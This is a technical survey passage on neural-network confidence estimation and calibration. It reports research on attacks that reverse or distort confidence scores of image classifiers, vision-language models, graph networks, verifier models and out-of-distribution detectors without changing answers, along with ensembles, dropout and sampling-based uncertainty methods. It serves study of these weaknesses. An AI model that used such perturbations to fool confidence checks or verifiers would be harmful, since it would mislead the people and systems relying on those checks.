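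The linear detectors had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection, much as Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network recognised the style of the evolved images. A CIFAR-10 network that Abbasi and Gagné trained with an extra class for CIFAR-100 images may have done the same. It put 95.4% of new CIFAR-100 images into that class, but they came from the same collection as the training examples. Lee and Kang found no such exaggeration when they used a separate validation collection to choose only a single constant. An engineer who trains anything more flexible should test it on a collection not used in training.

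## Where adversarial fragility makes confidence unreliable

An ordinary adversarial attack is designed to change the predicted class. But the class and the confidence both come from the logits, so a network that is easy to attack may also have unreliable confidence. Inputs that are easy to attack might have worse confidence estimates even when unaltered. An attacker might also change the confidence without changing the predicted class, or cause a detector of unfamiliar inputs to accept inputs it should reject.

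### Confidence on easily attacked inputs

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared confidence on fragile inputs, which lie close to the decision boundary, with confidence on robust ones. They estimated each test image's distance to the boundary with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, sorted the images by this distance and split them into ten equal groups. They measured accuracy and confidence only on the unaltered images. The networks classified 91.4% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

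On all three data sets, accuracy and confidence rose with the distance to the boundary, and mean confidence was above accuracy in every group. The fragile groups were generally the most overconfident and had the highest ECE, while the most robust groups had an ECE close to zero. On ImageNet, however, the most fragile group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that this is due to the larger training set and less overfitting.

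The predicted probabilities also had much higher variance across independent training runs in the fragile groups. The shape of the softmax curve would produce such a difference even if the margins of all images varied equally. With two classes, shifting the margin by up to 0.5 in either direction gives probabilities between 0.38 and 0.62 if the original margin was 0, but between 0.989 and 0.996 if it was 5.

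The correlation doesn't show that closeness to the boundary causes poor calibration. A blurred photograph of a cat may be both close to the boundary and hard to classify, and moving it away from the boundary would not make it clearer. The most robust groups also have accuracy near 100%, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

An error that affects all images equally can even produce most of the pattern. Suppose a network with two classes has logits that are all twice as large as they should be, so that its accuracy at margin m equals the confidence it ought to have at m/2. If the distance to the boundary is proportional to the margin, the overconfidence varies with distance as follows:

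| Margin | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The images closest to the boundary are well calibrated, those slightly farther away are the most overconfident, and the robust ones are nearly calibrated again. This pattern resembles the ImageNet result, although no experiment has tested this explanation for it. Fragility does not cause the overconfidence in this example, and temperature scaling with T = 2 would correct the confidence on all the images.

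A single correction was not enough for Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, where temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error only from 6.1% to 4.3%. Adaptive label smoothing, a training method that uses the ranking by fragility, lowered it to 2.3%, but a version without the ranking reached 2.7%.

An engineer who wanted to use the distance to the boundary as a warning would also need to know whether it provides information that the confidence doesn't. The comparison of ten groups can't show this, because confidence differs between the groups. That would require comparing fragile and robust inputs with the same confidence.

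### Moving confidence without changing the answer

An attacker who alters the input can create new errors in confidence as well as exploit existing ones. In the 10,000-pixel example, the image of class A has a margin of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. Suppose the network also wrongly assigns a second image to class A, with a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. By changing each pixel by 0.01, an attacker can lower the correct prediction's margin to 1 and raise the wrong one's to 2. The network still predicts A for both images, but its confidence is now 0.73 for the correct prediction and 0.88 for the wrong one.

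Reversing the order of two predictions takes a smaller change than altering either class might suggest. If the correct prediction has margin m₁ and the wrong one has a smaller margin m₂, their order reverses once the change per pixel exceeds

(m₁ − m₂) / (2‖w‖₁)

This is less than half of m₁/‖w‖₁, the change needed to alter the correct prediction. In the example, the order reverses when the change exceeds 0.005, while the first image keeps its class for changes up to 0.02.

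Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, applied this idea to ImageNet classifiers. Their attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, using only perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. To measure the damage, they suppose that a user accepts only the most confident predictions. They compute the error rate among those predictions and average it over every share the user might accept.

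If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the network's overall error rate, e. The worst possible ranking, with every wrong prediction above every correct one, would give about e(1 + log(1/e)). For ResNet-50, these values are 24% and 58%.

The table shows results for attackers who did not know the network's parameters and computed their perturbations on substitute networks. They could change each pixel by at most 0.005, slightly more than one step in an 8-bit image.

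| Network and confidence score | Before the attack | After the attack | If confidence were uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0% | 43.7% | 24.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax | 6.9% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks, averaged | 6.4% | 27.9% | 22.4% |
| VGG16, Monte Carlo dropout | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.8% |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with different neurons randomly switched off and derives the confidence from the averaged predictions. The attacks on ResNet-50 had an advantage because the substitutes were also ResNet-50 networks. When the attackers used substitutes with other designs against the ensemble, the error rose only to 18.2%. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted the attacks better than a single network, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones.

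Under the same limit, an attack with full access to the network raised the average error to 55.5% for ResNet-50 and 55.3% for EfficientNet-B0. The worst possible value for EfficientNet-B0 is 55.8%, so the attack had almost completely reversed its confidence ranking. Nearly all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

SelectiveNet, a design that learns during training which inputs to reject, was also vulnerable. Attackers with full access to the network raised the error rate among its accepted CIFAR-10 images from 0.7% to 8.3% for one version and from 0.1% to 8.0% for another. For both versions, they did more damage by attacking the softmax confidence than by attacking the part of the network that decides what to reject.

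The attack requires knowing which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attacker could get this information from another accurate model, and that some attackers wouldn't need it. For example, someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans could raise the confidence of every approval.

### Calibration under attack

Reversing the ranking is only one way to damage confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compared attacks that lower all confidences, raise all of them, or lower them for correct predictions and raise them for wrong ones. The table shows mean confidence and ECE on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 (88.1% accuracy) and a vision transformer (93.5% accuracy). None of the attacks changed the predicted classes.

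| Attack | ResNet-50 confidence | ResNet-50 ECE | Transformer confidence | Transformer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Lower all | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Raise all | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Lower correct, raise wrong | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |

Raising all confidences can push a network's average confidence above its accuracy by at most its error rate, so the potential damage to calibration is smaller for more accurate networks. The transformer's ECE even improved, because the model had been underconfident before the attack.

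In theory, the last attack could raise the ECE to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. This would happen if every wrong prediction had a confidence of 1 and every correct one had the lowest confidence that preserves the predicted class, about 1/K. For the ResNet-50 the limit is 0.99, far above the 0.606 that the attack reached in its limited number of attempts.

Confidence is easier to lower than to raise. On images that started at about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to the ResNet-50 to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. The softmax curve probably explains part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% requires changing the margin between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires a change of 2.4.

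Monitoring accuracy would not reveal such attacks, and existing detectors of adversarial examples also had more trouble with them. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 for ordinary attacks that only query the network, but 0.54, 0.90 and 0.71 for query-only attacks that lower confidence. The detectors did better against some attacks that use the network's gradients.

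Sun and Lampert's test, which compares whole distributions of confidence scores, might detect a fall in mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.47. But changing 2% of the images in a batch shifts the cumulative distribution by at most 0.02, well below the gap of about 0.05 that triggers an alarm with 1,000 images. An attacker who targets only a few images in a batch could therefore avoid detection.

### Vision-language models

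Vision-language models answer in text rather than with a single label. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether an attacker can still control a model's confidence when the entire text of the answer must stay the same. The study covers four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three benchmarks of questions about images. Each model was tested on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, half of which it had answered correctly.

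The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. After each attack, the researchers saved the image in ordinary 8-bit form and had the model answer again. They discarded any change to the image that altered even one character of the answer. Because the answers and their correctness stayed the same, any change in AUROC came from the confidence scores alone.

The study attacked seven scores, including the probability of the answer's tokens, probes, and a measure of how stable the answer is when the model's internal activations change. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 in the twelve combinations. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual results were below chance.

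An attacker without this knowledge can instead use the model's original confidence, lowering it where it was high and raising it where it was low. The researchers tested this on two of the seven scores, for which they had separate data to define "high" and "low". In all twelve combinations, the AUROC fell below chance, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

This works because the confidence score is informative before the attack. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.78 gives one with an AUROC of 0.22. A score that separates correct answers from wrong ones more accurately is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to reverse it.

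#### The one exception

The result that stayed above chance came from a probe that also takes the answer into account, tested with the model Molmo2-4B on the benchmark POPE. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer into two groups. If a share w of the pairs have identical answer texts, then

AUROC = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_different

where A_same and A_different are the AUROCs within the two groups. When a model answers "yes" to two questions and is right only once, the text of the answer can't help to separate the cases. Everything depends on the score, and an attacker can destroy the distinction if the ranges of values that each score can reach overlap.

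In the exceptional case, w was 0.525, but these ranges overlapped for only 36% of the pairs with identical answers. The AUROC was 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.52, which may be no better than chance, since its confidence interval includes 0.5. With InternVL3.5-2B on the same benchmark, w was similar, but the ranges overlapped for 99.8% of such pairs and the AUROC was only 0.002.

#### What the fixed answer leaves free

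Keeping the answer the same fixes only the most probable token at each step. The attacker can still change the probabilities of the other tokens, which could account for the effect. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how far the whole probability distribution could move at each step. For one of the probes, an average of 62% of the original effect remained, and the AUROC was still below chance in all twelve combinations. Under a stricter limit, 36% of the effect remained. The probe's confidence therefore depends partly on details of the token distribution and partly on internal signals that hardly affect that distribution.

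When the answers were long enough that no two were alike, the attack still pushed the token probability below chance on all four models, but it reversed the two main probes on only two models. On the other two, these probes kept AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.62, and the researchers found no property of the models that explains the difference.

#### When a system acts on the confidence

Many systems accept an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set such a threshold on clean images so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers. At that threshold, an attack designed for a different confidence score made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

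In one combination, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Accepting every answer would have given 50%, because half of the answers in the test were correct. After adjustment for the models' usual error rates, the attacked system did worse than one without a threshold in 8 of the 12 combinations. When the attack targeted the system's own score, the system did worse in all 12.

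The study also trained new probes to resist the attack, without changing the vision-language model. In one case, a lightly protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. With stronger protection, the AUROC under attack rose to 0.385, but the AUROC on clean images fell to 0.629. No probe was both clearly informative on clean images and clearly above chance under attack. A probe can resist the attack only by ignoring the signals that the attack changes, and these appear to include the ones that make it informative. Retraining the whole model might give a different result, but the study did not test this.

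#### A separate model as verifier

A system can use a second, independently trained model, the verifier, to check whether an answer is correct instead of relying on the answering model's own confidence. The table shows the verifier's average AUROC over twelve pairs of models. The attacker always had full access to the answering model, but its level of access to the verifier varied.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
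|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Only its accept or reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Its numerical score | 0.480 |
| Its parameters and gradients | 0.287 |

An attacker without access to the verifier did limited damage to it, but the answering model's own confidence had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images. This first attack was computed with knowledge of which answers were correct, and searching with the verifier's yes-or-no decisions did not reliably improve on it. The verifier's slightly higher figure when the attacker had access to its decisions therefore does not mean that this access protects it.

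The verifier offers protection if the attacker can't reach it, but its initial AUROC of 0.655 was lower than that of the answering models' own scores. The judgements that didn't change under attack were mostly those with very high initial confidence, because a small change could not move their scores across the threshold.

#### How realistic the attacker is

The main results assume a white-box attacker, who has the answering model's parameters and complete control over the image. These assumptions fit a system built on a publicly available model, but not a hosted model whose parameters are secret, since changes made for one model had little effect on another and no single change worked for all images. In this respect, the vision-language models differ from the image classifiers that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked through substitute networks.

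Some of the altered images looked different from the originals on close inspection. Saving them as medium-quality JPEGs reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. The study did not test attacks on methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree, so it provides little evidence of how well those methods would resist such attacks.

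### Bayesian, Dirichlet and graph networks

The weight uncertainty that Kristiadi and colleagues studied limits confidence far from the training data, but it hardly affects an attack in the 10,000-pixel example. If uncertain weights give the margin a standard deviation of 1, changing each pixel by 0.01 lowers the image's confidence from 0.84 to 0.70. When the weights are treated as exact, the same change lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. Images of similar brightness have almost the same uncertainty, so weight uncertainty also barely alters the change needed to reverse the order of two predictions.

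Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, point out that attackers can distort a Bayesian model's entire distribution of predictions as well as its most probable answer. Attacks have shown that Bayesian methods aren't guaranteed to be robust, despite some researchers' earlier hopes that they would be inherently so.

Dirichlet networks output a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, so they can indicate both the likely class and how much evidence supports it. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that these networks also fail to give reliable uncertainty estimates on perturbed inputs. They still compute their output from the input through the same kind of layers as standard classifiers.

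Dang and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. An attacker adds or removes a few links to change the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. For example, a fraudster might link an account to trusted ones to raise the model's confidence that it is legitimate. Or the fraudster might add links that lower the account's fraud score from 99% to 60%, so that the system no longer acts on it automatically.

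Because a link either exists or doesn't, attackers can't make arbitrarily small changes as they can with pixels. In a first version of the attack, raising confidence to nearly 1 was easy, but lowering it often failed because changing a single link could change the predicted class. Predictions with a confidence around 0.55 were especially likely to flip. A later version uses a search that avoids such links, and reportedly increased the ECE substantially while preserving accuracy.

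They also argue that networks with higher accuracy or more classes are more vulnerable to this kind of damage. A simple limiting case is consistent with this. If an attacker lowered every confidence to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the mean confidence would be below the accuracy q by q − 1/K, which grows with both q and K.

### Misleading detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also turn an image into a score and compare it with a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (a 2024 survey) separates attacks on these detectors from attacks on the classifier, because an attacker targeting a detector follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classification loss. In the survey, a detector is robust if it correctly identifies an image as familiar or unfamiliar under every permitted change to that image.

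For example, suppose a detector for the 10,000-pixel classifier accepts any image with a confidence of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. The familiar image with a margin of 2 falls below the threshold if each pixel changes by slightly more than 0.006. An unfamiliar image with a margin of 0.5 rises above it if each pixel changes by 0.009. The predicted class doesn't change in either case, so measuring robust accuracy would not reveal either error.

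*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) tested such changes on existing detectors and called the detectors "extremely brittle". The changes were too small to alter what the images show, but they lowered the scores of familiar images and raised those of unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues had already misled softmax confidence in a similar way with adjusted noise images.

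Detectors that work well on clean images can also fail. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested several with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and either CIFAR-10, which is similar, or SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Small targeted changes easily moved images across the threshold in either direction.

The detectors in this test included softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, which compares features, as Barkley and colleagues' simpler detector does. The network computes these features from the pixels, so an attacker who alters the pixels can change the features too. CLIP was also severely vulnerable. Combining several detectors reduced the damage, as did adjusting the Mahalanobis distance.

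How robust a detector appears depends on how large the test's perturbations are and which images it alters. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) criticises earlier evaluations for using only small perturbations, and distinguishes tests that alter only unfamiliar images from tests that alter familiar ones too. In the linear example, an unfamiliar image with a margin of 1 needs a change of 0.01 per pixel to overtake a familiar one with a margin of 2. An attacker who can alter both images needs only 0.005 per pixel, so a test that alters only the unfamiliar image would make the detector look twice as robust.

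One defence is to train the network on unfamiliar images that an attack has altered, but according to the 2022 paper, a small sample of such images can't represent all unfamiliar inputs. Attackers can also poison the training data. Obadinma and colleagues describe an attack by Zeng and colleagues that does this to make the network highly confident around selected unfamiliar inputs.

These experiments show that several strong detectors of their time were vulnerable. The experiments predate the detectors based on DINOv3, which may be more or less robust. High AUROCs on clean images don't show which, because Fort's detectors were also among the best available on clean images.

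### Steep scores

In all of these cases, a small change to the input can move a score a long way. For a classifier with two classes and confidence p, changing each pixel by up to ε can move the confidence by approximately

ε · p(1 − p) · ‖gₓ‖₁

where gₓ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. For the image with a confidence of 0.88, p(1 − p) is 0.105 and ‖gₓ‖₁ is 100, so a change of 0.005 per pixel moves the confidence by about 0.05. (The exact fall is from 0.88 to 0.82.) Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 typically moves it by only 0.0005.

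Two images that look the same to a person and receive the same answer should also receive about the same confidence. When they don't, the score evidently depends on something a person can't see in the image. But the score may still be informative on ordinary inputs, which seldom contain the pattern an attacker would choose. The vision-language models' scores had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83 before the attack, and these figures still apply, but only as long as nobody chooses the inputs in order to change the score.

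Making a score less steep doesn't necessarily protect it from attack. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measure the full range of uncertainty values an attacker can produce for each image. They argue that adversarial training narrows this range, partly because it makes networks less confident, and support this with tests of models from RobustBench. But Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave a network little protection against their attack.

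Both results can be right, because a narrower range may still be wide enough to reverse a ranking. If all logits in the 10,000-pixel example are divided by 4, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can set the first image's confidence anywhere from 0.56 to 0.68, instead of from 0.73 to 0.95. But the division also brings the confidences of different images closer together. Changes of 0.005 per pixel still reverse the order of the correct and the wrong prediction, and changes of 0.02 still change the first image's class. Adversarial training also changes which patterns the network uses, so it may do more than rescale the logits. Finding out requires measuring the ranking under attack as well as the range.

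A network can be perfectly calibrated and still be easy to attack, because calibration is measured on a set of inputs that doesn't include the nearby altered images. Temperature scaling can greatly lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but it doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example still fools the network.

A model can even stay fairly well calibrated under an attack that greatly lowers its accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues attacked an ensemble of a transformer and a ResNet-50 with perturbations designed to lower the transformer's confidence. The ensemble's mean confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.64, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen to between 59% and 69%. The ensemble remained fairly well calibrated because its confidence fell by about as much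 as its accuracy.

Robustness does not imply calibration either. A classifier that always predicts A with 0.99 confidence is immune to any perturbation, but if half of the images belong to class B, its ECE is 0.49. Enlarging all the logits of a robust network, as defensive distillation does, has a similar but milder effect.

Qin and colleagues measured a network's expected calibration error after a form of adversarial training that lowers confidence on attacked images. On clean CIFAR-10 images the error was 2.4%, about the same as the 2.5% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 it was 8.0%, compared with 6.1% after ordinary training.

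## Estimating confidence by adding noise

Softmax confidence comes from a single run of the network. Another way to estimate confidence is to run the network several times, adding a little noise each time, and check whether the answer changes. The idea is that an answer deserves more trust if small amounts of noise don't change it.

*A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives a small illustration with two handwritten digits. LeNet's two largest probabilities were 0.81 and 0.18 for the first digit, and 0.95 and 0.03 for the second. When the researchers inverted four random pixels in 50 copies of each image, the network misclassified 8 copies of the first digit and 5 of the second. In each of ten repetitions, it misclassified the first digit at least as often as the second.

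However, the softmax probabilities had already shown which digit was more fragile. In the 10,000-pixel classifier, the chance that pixel noise of a given strength changes a prediction depends only on the margin. Counting the noisy copies that keep the original prediction therefore ranks images of class A in the same order as their softmax confidence does.

A disturbance adds information beyond the margin only if it affects inputs with the same margin differently. Noise in the weights does so even in the linear example. The image with a grey level of 0.5 and a darker one with a grey level of 0.25 can both have a margin of 2, but their lengths are about 50 and 25. With noise of 0.02 per weight, the brighter image stays in class A in 97.7% of draws and the darker one in 99.997%.

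### Disturbing the parameters

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data D. Bayesian methods describe them by a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each set of weights after one has seen the data. The prediction is an average over K samples θ₁, …, θ_K from this distribution:

p(y | x, D) ≈ [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_K)] / K

Posterior samples should differ most where the training data constrain the weights least, whereas hardware faults disturb weights regardless of the data. Computing the exact posterior of a large network is impractical, so researchers approximate it. Kristiadi and colleagues' Laplace approximation does this after training. Variational inference instead learns a Gaussian distribution during training, usually with a mean and a standard deviation for every weight.

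Monte Carlo dropout is a simpler approximation. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training, to reduce overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) also use it at prediction time, running the network several times on the same input and taking the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They prove that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without further training.

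The size of the disturbance depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer chooses. Suppose dropout removes each pixel of the 10,000-pixel image with probability 0.2 and scales up the rest to compensate. The margin of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 1 for weight noise of 0.02, so practically every run predicts A. As with weight noise, this remains true when the pixel values are scaled up far beyond those in the training data. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists dependence on the dropout rate among the method's weaknesses and says that dropout underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

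An ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using them to estimate uncertainty. Dropout and Gaussian posteriors usually sample around one trained solution, while separate training runs can reach quite different ones. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) calls this diversity of solutions a leading explanation for the success of ensembles.

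### Turning disagreement into a number

Suppose there are two classes, and the five members of an ensemble give one of them probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.59. The uncertainty of a probability p can be expressed as its entropy:

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits if p is 0 or 1, and 1 bit if p is 0.5. The entropy of the mean, H(0.59), is 0.977 bits. Part of it reflects the members' own doubts, since their individual entropies are 0.286, 0.469, 0.971, 0.881 and 0.722 bits, with an average of 0.666. The rest is disagreement:

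disagreement = entropy of the mean − mean of the entropies = 0.977 − 0.666 = 0.311 bits

If all five members instead give a probability of 0.59, the confidence is the same but the disagreement is zero.

| Members' probabilities | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.977 | 0.666 | 0.311 |
| 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0 |

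Members might all give 0.59 for a photograph too blurred to show which class is right, and more training data would not help with such an image. The disagreement in the first row suggests that the training data did not settle the question, so more data might help. Gawlikowski and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. The calculation can misclassify model uncertainty as data uncertainty, because five networks that all fail to use the same visible clue would also agree on 0.59.

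### Comparisons under increasing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested whether these methods still give reliable confidence when images deteriorate (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019). They applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their ensembles had ten members, and the dropout and variational methods averaged 128 samples per image. The table gives the median ECE over the 80 corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

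| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration worsened with stronger corruption for every method. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well under weak corruption but much less well under strong corruption. Ensembles held up best. Extra parameters alone do not explain this, since doubling the filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five ensemble members.

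The ranking differed on some datasets. Variational inference did best on shifted and rotated MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. When they predicted clicks on advertisements and replaced some input categories at random, dropout had a lower median ECE than the ensemble (0.085 against 0.100). In the same test, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

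Zamyatin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2026 with an 18-layer ResNet and added BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weights and differ only in small learned scaling factors. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 images at the highest level of corruption. Disagreement is the quantity calculated above, up to the base of the logarithm.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
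|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |

The ensemble was again the best calibrated, but its ECE of 0.206 is still poor. BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network because its members hardly differed. Its inventors reported better results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute mainly to larger networks and longer training.

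Ensembles also did better than dropout when *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested transformers on ImageNet-C. Average accuracy was 57.1% for ensembles and 54.2% for dropout, with Brier scores of 0.55 and 0.57 (lower is better). An ensemble made from pruned copies of one model came close to the full ensemble. However, *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) introduces a variational method that gave better uncertainty estimates than ensembles under the strongest corruption on all the data sets tested. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

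### Disturbing the input

Test-time augmentation alters the input but not the weights. One network classifies several altered copies of an image, such as shifted, cropped or slightly noisy ones, and the predictions are averaged. Disagreement between the predictions can be measured as it is for an ensemble. The alterations must not change the correct answer, so one can mirror a photograph of a cat but not a handwritten 2. Randomized smoothing also takes a vote over the predictions for noisy copies, but uses it to derive a robustness guarantee.

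ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, replaces random alterations with one calculated from the gradient. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define its score S(x; T) as the largest softmax probability after all logits have been divided by a temperature T. They then change the image to raise this score:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

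This is the fast gradient sign method in reverse, because it makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts. ODIN classifies the image as familiar if S(x′; T) is above a threshold.

For small ε, the change raises log S by about ε‖∇ₓ log S‖₁. Liang and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rise more, which makes them easier to distinguish from unfamiliar images. ODIN therefore treats a strong response to a small change as a sign of familiarity, which is almost the opposite of trusting predictions that stay stable. The change would not help in the 10,000-pixel classifier, because the gradient of the margin has the same size everywhere and all margins would grow by 100ε.

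ODIN often uses a temperature of 1,000, far higher than calibration requires. Suppose a three-class network gives "dog" a logit 1 above "cat" and 9 above "truck" for a dog photograph, but 3 above both for an unfamiliar image. At T = 1, its confidence is 0.73 for the dog photograph and 0.91 for the unfamiliar image. At T = 1,000, the scores are 0.33444 and 0.33400, so the dog photograph ranks higher. The ranking at high temperatures depends on the average lead over all other classes (5 against 3 here), whereas at T = 1 it depends mainly on the lead over the closest competitor. The high-temperature scores are useful for ranking images but cannot be read as probabilities of being right.

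ODIN lowered the false acceptance rate for cropped TinyImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes more of ODIN's benefit to the temperature than to the change in the image. ODIN helped little when familiar and unfamiliar images were very similar. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar data, the rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

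They also chose T and ε separately for each unfamiliar collection, using 1,000 of its images, but reported that the choice of collection made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε using only familiar images.

### Disturbing a language model

Training a large language model several times is usually too expensive, so most methods for estimating confidence in these models need only one trained model. The simplest method samples several answers to the same question. The model and the question stay the same, and the answers vary because each token is chosen at random according to its probability.

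Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Suppose ten answers are all worded differently but express only three meanings, which occur seven, two and one times. The entropy over meanings is 1.16 bits, while the entropy over wordings is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. For long texts, *SeSE* (2025) describes a version that measures semantic entropy on questions about each claim and averages the results.

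Confidence can also be estimated by rewording the question. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) rewords a multiple-choice question ten times and measures confidence as the share of rewordings that lead to the same answer, so eight matching answers give 0.8. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works with models whose probabilities are hidden. The paper reports a large improvement in calibration for two Llama-2 models and Mistral 7B, all now old. *SPUQ* (2024) also varies the sampling temperature and the system message, the general instructions that precede a question.

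Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, provided that the test questions resemble those used to set it up. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that confidence can still vary substantially between paraphrases of a question. They train a small model on the language model's internal states and combine its predictions over several paraphrases. If only the test questions are paraphrased, guaranteeing the chosen rate requires a further condition on how the paraphrases are produced.

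*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds random noise to a language model's internal activations while sampling answers. The paper shows that this is equivalent to perturbing suitably chosen weights, so it approximates sampling from a posterior over weights without training another model. Combining noise with ordinary sampling detected wrong answers better than sampling alone.

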